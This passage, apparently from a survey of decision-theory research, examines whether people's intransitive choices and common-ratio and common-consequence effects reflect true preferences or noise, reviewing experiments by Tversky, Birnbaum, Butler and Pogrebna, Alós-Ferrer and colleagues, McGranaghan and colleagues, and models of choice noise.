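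Each student made 818 choices in total, answering every pair 20 times with at least five other pairs from the same set between repetitions. On the updated gambles, four students violated the inequalities, one of them significantly. On the gambles with equal averages, eight students violated them, but only the same student did so significantly. No student violated them significantly for the other prizes.

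A test that rarely rejects a model might be weak. To check this, Regenwetter and colleagues randomly drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that the mixture model rules out, and simulated 20 answers per pair for each set. The test rejected the model in 76.6% of cases. That figure is an average, and the test would miss small violations more often. It could also miss a person who cycles in both directions.

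### Birnbaum's objections

Birnbaum's method of analysing whole rounds of answers could detect such a person. Regenwetter and colleagues had considered analysing whole rounds but thought it would require much larger experiments. Ten pairs allow 1,024 possible sets of answers in each round, and a person who completes 20 rounds can give at most 20 of them.

Birnbaum also disputed the assumption that a person's answers are independent draws from fixed probabilities. If they were, two consecutive rounds would be no more alike than two rounds far apart. He checked Regenwetter and colleagues' data and found that, for 15 of the 18 students, rounds were less alike the further apart they were. If distance made no difference, the probability of at least 15 students showing this pattern would be 0.004. The students' preferences seem to have drifted during the experiment.

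Choice proportions alone can miss evidence of a cycle, as one student's answers show. This student chose a over b 90% of the time, b over c 85% and c over d 80%, but a over d only 20%. The violation of the triangle inequality was not significant (p = 0.09), yet the student gave exactly this cycle of answers in 12 of the 20 rounds. Someone who draws a new ranking for every question would do so in at most 31.6% of rounds, so the chance of 12 or more such rounds would be at most 0.008. But there were 18 students and five ways to pick four gambles out of five, so one result this extreme could well be an accident. Birnbaum said that it might or might not be real.

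Regenwetter's group disputed Birnbaum's evidence on independence. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, objected that he had invented test statistics with unknown false-alarm rates even though a test with known properties was available. They also reported that his results did not replicate within the same participant.

This dispute is more about method than about Tversky's gambles. Birnbaum agreed that very little evidence supported the cycles Tversky had claimed. Birnbaum and colleagues later listed three attempts to replicate the experiment, including the one in Illinois, and none reproduced the original pattern. Birnbaum suspected that a few of Tversky's students did have cyclic preferences, perhaps because two nearly equal discs looked identical to them. In that case, those students might have chosen transitively if the cards had shown the probabilities as numbers.

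### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Tversky's gambles may be poorly suited to revealing cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, started instead from a puzzle that the mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula published in 1959. In an example with three independent investments, A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B pays $3 million for certain, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A beats B with probability 2/3, and B beats C with probability 2/3. But C beats A with probability 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, because it wins whenever it pays $5 million and also when it pays $2 million and A pays $1 million. Someone who always picks the likelier winner will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. They may have a good reason to, for example if a bonus goes to whoever picks the better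 of two investments.

Butler and Pogrebna used the puzzle as a guide to building ten sets of three lotteries, without assuming that people choose this way. They then raised some prizes to allow for risk aversion and added a control set modelled on the older preference-reversal bets. Their most productive set follows.

| Lottery | Three equally likely prizes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
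| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

One hundred students at the University of Warwick answered every pair twice, with other tasks in between, and played one of their choices for real money. In this set they chose Y over X 71.5% of the time, Z over Y 64.5% and X over Z 73%. About 60% of the students made cyclic choices each time.

The average rate of cycles across the ten sets was 26.5%, which is weak evidence by itself because coin tossing produces 25%. The repetition of the same cycles is stronger evidence. In 117 of the 1,000 combinations of student and set (11.7%), the student gave the same cycle both times. Someone with a fixed transitive ranking and the same error rate on all three questions would do this at most 3.1% of the time, which is the rate for coin tossing. In the control set, only one student repeated a cycle, while 51 repeated a transitive pattern.

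Rankings that change from question to question do not explain the strongest examples of cycles either. A person who draws a new ranking for each question gives any particular cycle at most 8/27 of the time, and so gives it twice at most 8.8% of the time. In the set above, 26 of the 100 students gave the same cycle twice, and in another set 17 did. The more consistent half of the students also had more cycles than the rest, an average of 6.2 out of a possible 20 compared with 4.6, whereas carelessness would have produced more cycles in the less consistent half.

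Butler and Pogrebna also argued from choices among all three lotteries. In the set above, students chose the certain £10 over Z 35.5% of the time, but they chose it from all three lotteries 48.5% of the time. This violates regularity, as the decoy effect does, so it counts against random utility models, but it does not show that preferences between pairs form a cycle.

Small changes to the prizes greatly reduced the number of cycles. When Butler and Pogrebna gave X a lowest prize of £5 and Z one of £3, and raised Z's top prize to £30 to compensate, cycles fell from 119 out of 200 to 42.

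### Birnbaum's reanalysis

Error rates can differ between questions, so a cycle could recur because one of the three questions is especially confusing. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, allowed for this by fitting his true-and-error model with a separate error rate for each question.

He had spent years attributing other people's cycles to error, but he found convincing evidence of true cycles in three sets. He estimated that 51% (95% confidence interval 40–62%), 34% (19–52%) and 38% (24–59%) of students had true cycles in these sets. The estimate averaged 18% over all 11 sets, including the control.

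In the original puzzle, a student who picks the likelier winner would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Most of the observed cycles ran in the opposite direction, and in the set that produced the most cycles, nobody gave the puzzle's cycle twice. According to Birnbaum, regret theory predicts cycles in the direction that did appear. But he had earlier found systematic violations of another condition that regret theory implies, so these cycles are not enough to make the theory acceptable.

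The 51% estimate is unreliable because the model fits that set badly. It attributes the opposite cycle to another 37% of students. At Birnbaum's estimated error rates, about 13 students should then have repeated that cycle, but none did. The students also ranked the three lotteries between the two rounds, which may have changed some of their preferences. The 26 students who gave the same cycle twice are firmer evidence than the estimate.

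### Using response times

Most of these analyses compare how well different models fit, so a critic can always propose another transitive model with a different kind of noise. Ranyard and colleagues' comparison of a threshold model with the additive difference model has the same limitation. Both models can produce cycles, so the comparison provides more evidence about how people might arrive at a cycle than about whether they have one.

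Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, tried to rule out a very general class of transitive models. They used the fact that people usually answer easy questions faster than hard ones. Someone who occasionally chooses y over x by mistake probably does so when the two seem almost equally good, and so will tend to answer slowly.

The method has four steps.

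1. Assume that each time a person compares x and y, they have a momentary strength of preference V. They choose x if V is positive and y if it is negative. V varies from occasion to occasion, and its average is the person's underlying preference.
2. Assume that the further V is from zero, in either direction, the faster the person answers.
3. For every length of time t, count how often the person had chosen x by then and how often they had chosen y. If x is never behind, and is ahead for some t, conclude that the person prefers x.
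4. Repeat this for each pair in a possible cycle. If the conclusions are x over y, y over z and z over x, the preferences themselves are cyclic.

Step 3 works whatever the distribution of the noise. An answer within time t means that V was further from zero than some cutoff c. If x is never behind, V must be above c at least as often as it is below −c, for every c. The average of V is

E[V] = ∫₀^∞ [P(V > c) − P(V < −c)] dc,

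so it cannot be negative.

The same argument covers changing rankings. If a person's utility for each option varies from occasion to occasion, the average of V for x and y is the average utility of x minus that of y. Average utilities are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle. If Jim's adviser answers faster when one walk is much shorter than the other, then x must fall behind at some point in at least one of her three comparisons. The method would not count her choices as a cycle, even though they look cyclic.

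Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give two examples from an earlier experiment, in which people chose between gambles ranging from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400. One participant chose the $500 gamble over the $475 gamble 55% of the time, $475 over $450 80% of the time, and $450 over $500 60% of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, but the last comparison failed the timing condition, so the method left the case undecided. Another participant chose $400 over $425 65% of the time, $425 over $450 90% of the time, and $450 over $400 60% of the time. All three comparisons met the condition, so the method classified these preferences as cyclic. This participant chose the better chance when the gambles were close and the larger prize when they were further apart, the opposite of what Tversky's students did.

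The method was applied to two existing data sets. Clintin Davis-Stober and colleagues had asked 60 people to choose from each of 20 pairs 48 times, and Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues had asked 30 people in a brain scanner to choose from each of ten pairs 20 times.

| | Davis-Stober's data | Kalenscher's data |
|---|---|---|
| Choices where the method identified a preference | 56.7% | 77.0% |
| Possible cycles where it identified every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
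| Share of those that were cyclic, for the median person | 19.7% | 9.1% |

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of nontransitive preferences. That is too strong, because their theorem assumes that response times depend only on the strength of preference. If a participant sometimes hurries and looks only at the prizes, and at other times weighs the probabilities carefully, the fast answers will favour large prizes even if the participant doesn't prefer them on average.

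The theorem also concerns exact distributions, while the experimenters had a limited number of answers for each pair. Suppose someone answers 20 times by tossing a coin, at random speeds. If we apply the condition to those answers, one option or the other will meet it in about 35% of pairs. When this happens for all three pairs in a set of three options, the apparent preferences will form a cycle a quarter of the time. The method identified preferences in far more than 35% of pairs, so most of them are probably real. But some of the cycles could be due to chance, especially where a person barely favoured one option.

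The percentages also cannot be converted into numbers of people or mistakes. Regenwetter and colleagues show why with a ranking of 102 items. Reversing a single pair creates one cycle of three if one item lies between them in the ranking, or 100 if they are at opposite ends.

### How many people have cyclic preferences

For gambles like Tversky's, probably only a small share of people have cycles that noise can't explain. In the Illinois experiment, it was one person in 18. In a 2007 study by Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez, 327 people chose among similar gambles with prizes 100 times as large, and Birnbaum estimated that about 1% of them had truly cyclic preferences. The response-time results suggest that these figures may be too low, but don't yet provide a replacement count.

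For the lotteries that Butler and Pogrebna designed, the share is clearly larger. Between 5 and 26 of the 100 students gave the same cycle twice, depending on the set. Some of the lower counts could be noise, but the counts of 17 and 26 are very hard to explain without true cycles. Many students who had a cycle in one set gave consistent transitive answers in others, so people do not divide neatly into those who have a utility function and those who don't. A single ranking may describe someone's choices well across most lotteries and still fail on a set where the combination of prizes and probabilities can lead people to choose in a cycle.

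## Do violations of independence survive once noise is allowed for?

Unlike cycles, which test transitivity, Allais's problems and their common-ratio variants test independence. Hardly anyone disputes that many people take the sure prize in the first choice and the riskier gamble in the second, but researchers disagree about whether these people would still switch if their choices contained no noise.

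In the common-ratio experiments, people choose between options A and B, and between options C and D. A is a prize for certain, and B is a larger prize with probability p. C and D are A and B with both winning probabilities multiplied by r, the common ratio. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, A is 3,000, B is an 80% chance of 4,000, and r is 0.25. Under expected utility, people should choose A and C, or B and D. An experiment shows the common ratio effect if more people choose A and D than choose B and C, and the reverse effect if fewer do.

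### How often the effects appear

*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) collects 143 versions of this experiment from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of answers. The common ratio effect appeared in 85 versions (59%) and the reverse effect in 15 (10%), while 43 (30%) showed no effect. A companion study by the same economists covers 81 experiments on Allais's common-consequence problem from 29 articles. The usual switch appeared in 38 (47%) and the opposite switch in 16 (20%), while 27 (33%) showed no effect. Selective publication probably doesn't explain these figures, at least for the common ratio effect, because many of the articles were about something else, such as how households or drug addicts make decisions.

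The common ratio, r, matters most. Each reduction of 0.1 in r raises the share of people who choose A and D by about 5 percentage points. The display also matters, as the share is about 21 points higher when experimenters state simple probabilities than when they describe frequencies or gambles in several stages. An experiment in the collection, by Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, shows both effects. It offered a choice between $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $40, and 137 people answered each version.

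| Common ratio | Simple format: chose A and D | Simple format: chose B and C | Frequency format: chose A and D | Frequency format: chose B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 36 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 54 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 87 | 2 | 41 | 7 |

The effect is also more common when the two prizes are close together. In another experiment in the collection, Blavatskyy offered 93 people a choice between a 75% chance of $40 and a smaller sum for certain, and then divided both probabilities by three. When the smaller sum was $35, 14 people chose A and D, and six chose B and C. When it was $15, five chose A and D, and 31 chose B and C.

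The effect of the stakes is less clear. People choose A and D more often when hypothetical prizes are very large. With real money, they seem to choose A and D less often as the prizes grow, but this relation is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between experiments in the same country. The median top prize in the real-money experiments was only $34, so they provide little evidence about how people choose when real prizes are very large.

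Blavatskyy and colleagues reserve judgement on whether the 59% is strong evidence against expected utility. Most researchers used designs that favour the effect, and other designs would have produced a different figure. Either unusual preferences or ordinary preferences combined with mistakes could explain this dependence on design.

### How noise can produce the effect

Loomes pointed out in 2005 that one common kind of noise produces the common ratio effect even if everyone maximises expected utility. Let g be the expected utility of A minus that of B. Multiplying the probabilities by r shrinks this gap to rg, so if the noise stays the same size, mistakes become more frequent.

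Suppose that g is 1 and that the noise in each comparison is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The person then chooses A with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If r is 0.25, the gap between C and D is 0.25, and the person chooses C with probability Φ(0.25), or 60%. If the two choices are independent, the four possible patterns have these probabilities:

| | Chooses C | Chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A | 50% | 34% |
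| Chooses B | 9.5% | 6% |

The Allais-type switch is about 3.5 times as common as its opposite, even though the person's underlying preferences satisfy independence. Finding more switches in one direction than the other therefore isn't enough to refute expected utility.

This account also predicts some of the conditions that the meta-study found. A smaller r brings the choice between C and D closer to a coin toss, so it should strengthen the effect. If most people prefer B, the account predicts the reverse effect. In Blavatskyy's experiment with $15 for certain, 9% of people chose A and 37% chose C, which is closer to half, as noise would predict. But when the certain sum was $30, 72% chose A and 87% chose C, which is further from half, even though the second choice should have been harder.

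Noise of this kind cannot make one person choose A over B most of the time and D over C most of the time, but it can produce that pattern in a group. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A and C, always choose A, and toss a coin between C and D. The rest always choose B and D. Then two thirds of the group choose A but only one third choose C, even though everyone's preferences are consistent with expected utility.

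McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that we can therefore infer little from the usual experiments without strong assumptions about noise. If we assume only that people choose the option they prefer at least half the time, a group of expected-utility maximisers can choose A up to 50 percentage points more often than C. Most earlier experiments fall within that limit, including Kahneman and Tversky's, where 80% chose A and 35% chose C.

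But to fit those two figures, the people who prefer B and D would have to choose A by mistake at least a third of the time and C at most an eighth of the time. A shrinking gap, which makes the second choice harder, would have the opposite effect. If mistakes are at least as common in the second choice as in the first, nobody can be more than twice as likely to choose A as C. With 35% choosing C, at most 70% should choose A. The observed 80% is above this limit, but with 95 respondents the excess is only about one standard error. So Kahneman and Tversky's best-known demonstration does not by itself rule out noise as the explanation.

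Some later results are harder to attribute to noise. In Leland and colleagues' experiment with r = 0.05 and the simple format, 93% chose A and 31% chose C. This difference of 62 points exceeds even the generous limit. In the frequency format, 93% chose A and 68% chose C, a difference of 25 points that ordinary noise could explain. The gambles were the same in both formats, so whether the difference exceeded what noise could explain depended on how the experimenters displayed the gambles.

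### Asking for values instead of choices

McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking 900 participants in an online experiment for *paired valuations*. Two questions of this kind would be:

- What sum for certain is as good as an 80% chance of $30?
- What sum, received with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $30?

Under expected utility, both answers are the sum m for which u(m) = 0.8u($30). Someone with a genuine common ratio preference likes the riskier gamble more in the second question than in the first, so they should name a higher sum there. Noise moves individual answers up and down. But if someone follows expected utility and the errors in their two answers are jointly symmetric around the true value, the second answer should be higher than the first about as often as it is lower.

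The 2024 study found no systematic common ratio preference. Individuals differed substantially, and their valuations helped predict their later answers to the usual paired choices. But even people whose valuations showed no common ratio preference could show the common ratio effect in their choices. On this evidence, noise could have produced much of the effect reported in earlier studies.

### Whether valuations are a fairer test

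Federico Echenique and Gerelt Tserenjigmid, in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), object that this test has biases of its own. They point out that noise in utility becomes lopsided when people express it in money. Suppose that u is the square root of money and the prize is $100. An 80% chance of the prize is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 units of utility, so the correct answer to both questions is $64. If noise adds or subtracts 0.4 units in the first question, the person answers $70.56 or $57.76, which average $64.16. In the second question all the expected utilities are a quarter as large, so the same noise has four times the effect. The person answers $92.16 or $40.96, which average $66.56. The averages differ even though the person satisfies expected utility.

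Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, when p is above one half, suitable noise and risk aversion can generate any pair of positive average valuations. This is a serious problem for comparing averages, and McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledged it. But in the example, the bias looks like a common ratio preference, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues failed to find one. The noise in the first question would have to be more than four times as large as in the second to hide a real preference.

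A researcher can avoid the problem with averages by counting how many people name a higher sum in the second question, but this count depends on how the errors in the two answers are related. Even if each error is symmetric around zero, one can exceed the other three quarters of the time when the two are related in a particular way. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that such a relationship is possible, but they don't show that it exists in people's answers.

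They also question the noise model that made paired choices look biased. If noise affects the utilities of the prizes instead of the comparison between gambles, A has utility u(x) + εₓ and B has utility p[u(y) + εᵧ], where x and y are the prizes. Multiplying both utilities by r also multiplies the noise, so the same gamble still has the higher utility. Under this *random expected utility* model, people must choose A and C equally often, and any systematic difference refutes the theory.

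If noise is instead added to each gamble separately, the utilities on any given occasion almost never satisfy independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that such a model represents expected utility poorly. That is a reasonable objection to calling it an expected-utility model, but it doesn't show that people's mistakes follow the other model. Someone could have expected-utility preferences and still find two small chances hard to compare.

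They prefer a stricter test, the *strong paired choice test*, which remains valid under both models. It counts a violation only when a majority prefers the safer option in one pair and a majority prefers the riskier option in the other, so a difference between how often people choose A and C is not enough. Of the 143 experiments in the meta-study, 41% show the common ratio effect by this test and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own paired choices from 2024, the figures are 10% each.

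The 41% is substantial, but it is a share of groups, not people. The example with two thirds and one third shows how a group can fail the strong test even if everyone in it satisfies expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that pooled data are useful only if people share some preferences, which is a large assumption when people differ in how much risk they will accept. They also count majorities whether or not they are statistically significant.

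Their better argument against relying on the 50-point limit is that it can hide real violations. They simulated choices by people with prospect-theory preferences that strongly violate expected utility. Their strong test detected the violation in 9,727 of 10,000 simulations, while the 50-point limit detected it in three. An experiment that falls within the limit is therefore compatible with expected utility but provides hardly any evidence for it.

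The choice of prizes and probabilities could also explain why the 2024 study found so little. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities on a simulated person with prospect-theory preferences. The person switched from A to D in only 383 of them (10.5%), because in most of the others one option was too much more attractive than the other for the preference to switch. That is close to the 10% rate in the 2024 data, but the simulated person never switched in the opposite direction, whereas in the data the reverse effect was as common as the standard one. A weak version of prospect theory is therefore not enough to explain those results.

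### Asking the same people eleven times

Researchers can avoid the problem of mixed groups by asking each person the same questions many times. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students at the University of Zurich choose between the gambles in each of 18 pairs, eleven times per pair. The pairs included three common-ratio and three common-consequence problems. In one common-ratio problem, the students chose between 16 Swiss francs for certain and an 80% chance of 21 francs, and between a 25% chance of 16 francs and a 20% chance of 21. Each student was paid according to one of their choices, picked at random.

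Every student gave different answers to the same question at least once. But on average across the three common-ratio problems, 84% chose the certain prize (A) in most repetitions of the first choice, while 58% chose the riskier gamble (D) in most repetitions of the second. At least 42% of students must therefore have mostly chosen A in the first and D in the second. Noise in a small number of answers would produce some of these switches. Someone who chooses C 60% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, has about a 25% chance of choosing D in most of eleven repetitions. For noise alone to raise that chance to 42%, students would have to choose C and D at much closer to equal rates.

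Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then applied the response-time method they also used to look for cycles. It identified a preference in 89% of cases. The table includes only students for whom the method identified a preference in both choices of a problem.

| Problem | Students | Preferred the riskier gamble to a certain prize | Preferred the riskier gamble when neither was certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ratio 1 | 94 | 9% | 61% |
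| Common ratio 2 | 95 | 12% | 65% |
| Common ratio 3 | 97 | 14% | 52% |
| Common consequence 1 | 84 | 37% | 52% |
| Common consequence 2 | 90 | 33% | 31% |
| Common consequence 3 | 93 | 34% | 53% |

The differences are significant in every problem except the second common-consequence one. In the three common-ratio problems, at least 49, 51 and 36 of the 115 students must have had preferences that switched in Allais's direction. Eleven answers are few for estimating a distribution of response times. Even so, the common-ratio switches are too numerous to dismiss as ordinary mistakes, though the evidence for the common-consequence effect is weaker.

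Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that earlier choice data had not settled the question, but they object to treating the 2024 valuations as evidence that the effect is absent, because the valuation test assumes symmetric noise. If noise in choices were symmetric, their response-time condition should always hold. It failed in 10.5% of cases in this experiment and in 23% to 43% of cases in three other data sets. Some of those failures may be due to too few answers, so the failure rates don't measure how asymmetric the noise is, but they cast some doubt on the assumption of symmetry.

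### Why choices and valuations may disagree

The choice and valuation results may also disagree because the tasks differ. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) examined whether people apply the same preferences when choosing and when stating values. O'Donoghue and Sprenger are also among McGranaghan's co-authors.

They first showed that choices and valuations can give different results even when preferences are stable. A person who prefers the safer option might choose it 60% of the time but give valuations that favour it 90% of the time, simply because choices are noisier. Averaging over people with different preferences allows larger discrepancies. In 323 earlier experiments, people usually chose the safer option more often than their valuations implied. But even under O'Donoghue and colleagues' strongest assumptions about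 noise, only 20% of these experiments differed significantly from what stable preferences allow.

O'Donoghue and colleagues got a different result with a more powerful test. They used data from McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments, in which the same people had both made choices and stated valuations. Assuming normally distributed preferences and noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. People tended to be more cautious in choices than in valuations when one option was certain and the other was a gamble with a single prize, but there was no systematic difference when both were single-prize gambles.

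This matters for the common ratio effect because A against B is a comparison of the first kind and C against D is one of the second. If people are more cautious when choosing between A and B than when valuing them, but not with C and D, choices will show a larger common ratio effect than valuations. The 2024 valuations could then be accurate and still understate the effect in choices. The difference between choices and valuations does not show which is closer to what people want.

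People could have one stable preference and still give inconsistent answers across valuation tasks. As O'Donoghue and colleagues describe it, recent work by Shubatt and Yang attributes these inconsistencies to a noisy sense of value, which interacts with what each task requires. The resulting errors need not cancel out, so a valuation can be systematically too high or too low. Shubatt and Yang report experimental evidence that fits this account. If they are right, using valuations instead of choices can remove one distortion but introduce another.

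### The two effects together

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues found a systematic common ratio preference in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), two years after the same team had failed to find one with the same kind of task. In the new study, 2,102 online participants stated values for problems that covered 20 combinations of p and r, many of them previously untested. Each participant saw four combinations and later made related choices.

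The 2026 study tested three implications of independence with three comparisons. In one example they are:

1. $27 for certain, or a 90% chance of $35
2. $27 for certain, or a gamble with a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35
3. a 10% chance of $27, or a 9% chance of $35

Comparisons 1 and 3 form a common-ratio problem, and comparisons 2 and 3 form a common-consequence problem. The gamble in comparison 2 is a mixture of the two options in comparison 1, with a 90% chance of the certain $27 and a 10% chance of the original gamble. Comparisons 1 and 2 therefore show whether people like or dislike mixtures.

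Participants stated how large the higher prize would have to be for them to find the two options equally good. Under expected utility, the answer must be the same in all three comparisons. Cumulative prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, implies about $40 in comparison 1, $43 in comparison 2 and $29 in comparison 3. A person with those preferences shows both of Allais's effects and dislikes the mixture.

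When p was large and r was small, as in the classic problems, average valuations showed both effects and only a limited liking for mixtures. Across much of the rest of the range, people showed a modest common ratio preference, a strong *reverse* common-consequence preference and a clear liking for mixtures. In the example, people with this pattern would require the lowest prize in comparison 2, a higher one in comparison 3 and the highest in comparison 1.

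| | Common ratio preference | Common consequence preference | Attitude to mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | none | none | neutral |
| Most leading alternatives | standard | standard | dislike or neutral |
| Average valuations over much of the range | standard, but modest | reverse | liking |

The common ratio preference grew as r fell, and disappeared at the two largest values of r. The common-consequence preference depended mainly on p, and changed from standard to reverse as p fell. These results help explain why some studies find standard effects, some find reverse effects and others find none. They also suggest that the classic problems come from an unrepresentative part of the range of parameter values, where the familiar theories work best.

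McGranaghan and colleagues found the same average pattern in paired choices, although with more noise. They had used pilot data to select choices in which the biases from noise should roughly cancel. The agreement is evidence against a distortion specific to valuations, which would not be expected to appear in choices as well. The number of people who have these preferences is less clear. The average pattern was also the most common individual pattern, but it accounted for only 15% of observations. McGranaghan and colleagues estimated that about half of the variation in valuations came from differences in preferences and the rest from noise.

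None of the leading theories that McGranaghan and colleagues considered predicts the combination, so they proposed a new model of "upside potential". In this model, people trade off the total chance of winning something against the expected value they place on the winnings. The mixture in the example offers a 99% chance of winning something and some chance of the larger prize, so it appeals to someone who finds a 10% risk of getting nothing too high. They devised the model after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data. Like prospect theory, it keeps preferences transitive but gives up independence, because the value of an extra chance of winning depends on the other chances in the gamble.

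## What kind of noise do people show?

If noise can produce part of the common ratio effect, it matters what the noise is like. Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley–Terry model both make the simplest assumption, that every option's value varies independently and by the same amount, so the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap in their utilities. Experiments have contradicted two predictions of this *equal-noise* assumption: that people will often choose an option that is plainly worse if it is only a little worse, and that their choices will satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

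### Options that are plainly worse

Hardly anyone finds it as hard to choose between $10 and $10.10 as between two quite different gambles that are worth nearly the same to them. If people's noise were equal for every choice, both choices would be just as hard.

He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer that shows how large the error is. For each of 21 Caltech students, the experimenters adjusted a low-risk gamble and a high-risk gamble until the student chose each about half the time. They then added two gambles, one plainly better than the low-risk gamble and one plainly worse. Neither was plainly better or worse than the high-risk gamble.

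| | Chosen over the low-risk gamble | Chosen over the high-risk gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble better than the low-risk one | 95% | 78% |
| Gamble worse than the low-risk one | 4% | 33% |

These students valued the low-risk and high-risk gambles equally, so if the noise were equal, the two figures in each row should be the same. Instead, students chose the worse gamble about eight times as often when it was not obvious that it was worse. If the noise is normally distributed, its standard deviation must have been about twice as large in the second column as in the first for the better gamble, and about four times as large for the worse one.

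Birnbaum and his colleagues found that people choose dominated gambles when the dominance is hard to see, but do so much less often when experimenters make the same comparison easier. The amount of noise therefore depends on how hard the comparison is, not just on the values of the two gambles.

### Buses, gambles and rectangles

Assuming that the noise on similar options is independent can produce bad predictions, as a standard example from transport economics shows. A traveller takes a car half the time and a blue bus half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Since all three options have the same utility, equal and independent noise implies that the traveller will choose each a third of the time, which raises bus travel from a half to two thirds. A more sensible prediction is that the traveller will still drive half the time and divide the other half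 between the buses, because whatever makes the blue bus attractive on a particular morning makes the red one attractive too.

With pairs of options, the same mistake leads to violations of strong stochastic transitivity. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews the experiments. Violations occurred in 25% of sets of three gambles in one study, 26% in another where the prizes were cigarettes, and 46% of sets of three celebrities when people said which one they would rather talk to for an hour.

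These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who finds all three options equally good satisfies strong stochastic transitivity exactly, but the proportions observed in a finite number of their choices will violate it about three quarters of the time. Violations that follow a predictable pattern are more informative. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues used three gambles with almost the same average payoff:

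- A: a 29% chance of $3
- B: a 5% chance of $17.50
- C: a 9% chance of $9.70

People favoured A over B by 59% to 41% and B over C by 72% to 28%. Case V would then predict 79% for A over C, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 72%, but the observed figure was 51%. Mellers and Karen Biagini's explanation was that B and C have similar chances of winning, so people comparing them concentrate on the prizes, and B's $17.50 looks much better than C's $9.70. Rieskamp and colleagues calculated the percentages from ratings of how strongly people preferred one gamble to the other, so the percentages are less direct evidence than counts of choices.

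Busemeyer found the same problem by varying what he compared two gambles with. Both gambles had an average payoff of zero, but the standard deviation of the payoffs was 5¢ for one and 50¢ for the other.

| | Chosen over losing 1¢ for sure | Chosen over winning 1¢ for sure |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk gamble | 75% | 30% |
| High-risk gamble | 56% | 50% |

If people's choices were equally noisy for both gambles, the first column would imply that the low-risk gamble has the higher utility, and the second column would imply the opposite. The figures make sense if people can easily tell whether the low-risk gamble is better than a guaranteed cent, but find it hard to tell whether the high-risk gamble is.

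Some violations occur in tasks that have a correct answer. Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. When the shapes were similar, the inmates picked the slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time. When the shapes differed, they picked it only 67% of the time, although the difference in area was the same.

### Hard comparisons or different tastes

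Most of these figures combine answers from many people, and people with different tastes can produce the same violations even if none of them finds one comparison harder than another. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. The following group would produce exactly these figures even if everyone in it always chose the snack they liked better, so the figures don't show that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit.

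| Share of people | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

People also differ in how noisy they are. In an experiment by Hey in 2001, described by Rieskamp and colleagues, 53 people answered the same 100 questions in each of five sessions. Individual rates of inconsistency ranged from 1% to 21%.

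Si worked out which patterns a mixed population can produce if each member has equal noise. For example, proportions of 90%, 90% and 60% are impossible because they violate the triangle inequality. In both the snack data and a second data set of image-similarity judgments, differences between people accounted for more of the results than difficult comparisons did, and the model that allowed only such differences was also less able to fit random data.

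Differences in taste could also explain Mellers's results, in which the choice proportions satisfy the triangle inequality. Busemeyer's figures could arise if some participants nearly always took the high-risk gamble and others nearly always refused it. But differences in taste do not easily explain the Caltech results. The experimenters made the low-risk and high-risk gambles equally attractive to each student separately, so if the noise were equal, the figures in each row would match for every student, and therefore on average. Unless the adjustment was very inaccurate, the noise must have differed between pairs.

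### Noise that depends on the pair

One repair is to let each pair of options have its own amount of noise. In the *moderate utility* model, which He and Natenzon analysed,

P(x,y) = F([u(x) − u(y)] / d(x,y)).

F is an increasing function with F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so equal utilities give a probability of one half. The distance d(x,y) represents how hard x and y are to compare, and d(x,z) is never more than d(x,y) + d(y,z). If d is the same for every pair, the model reduces to one with equal noise. Thurstone's general formula is another special case, in which F is the cumulative normal distribution.

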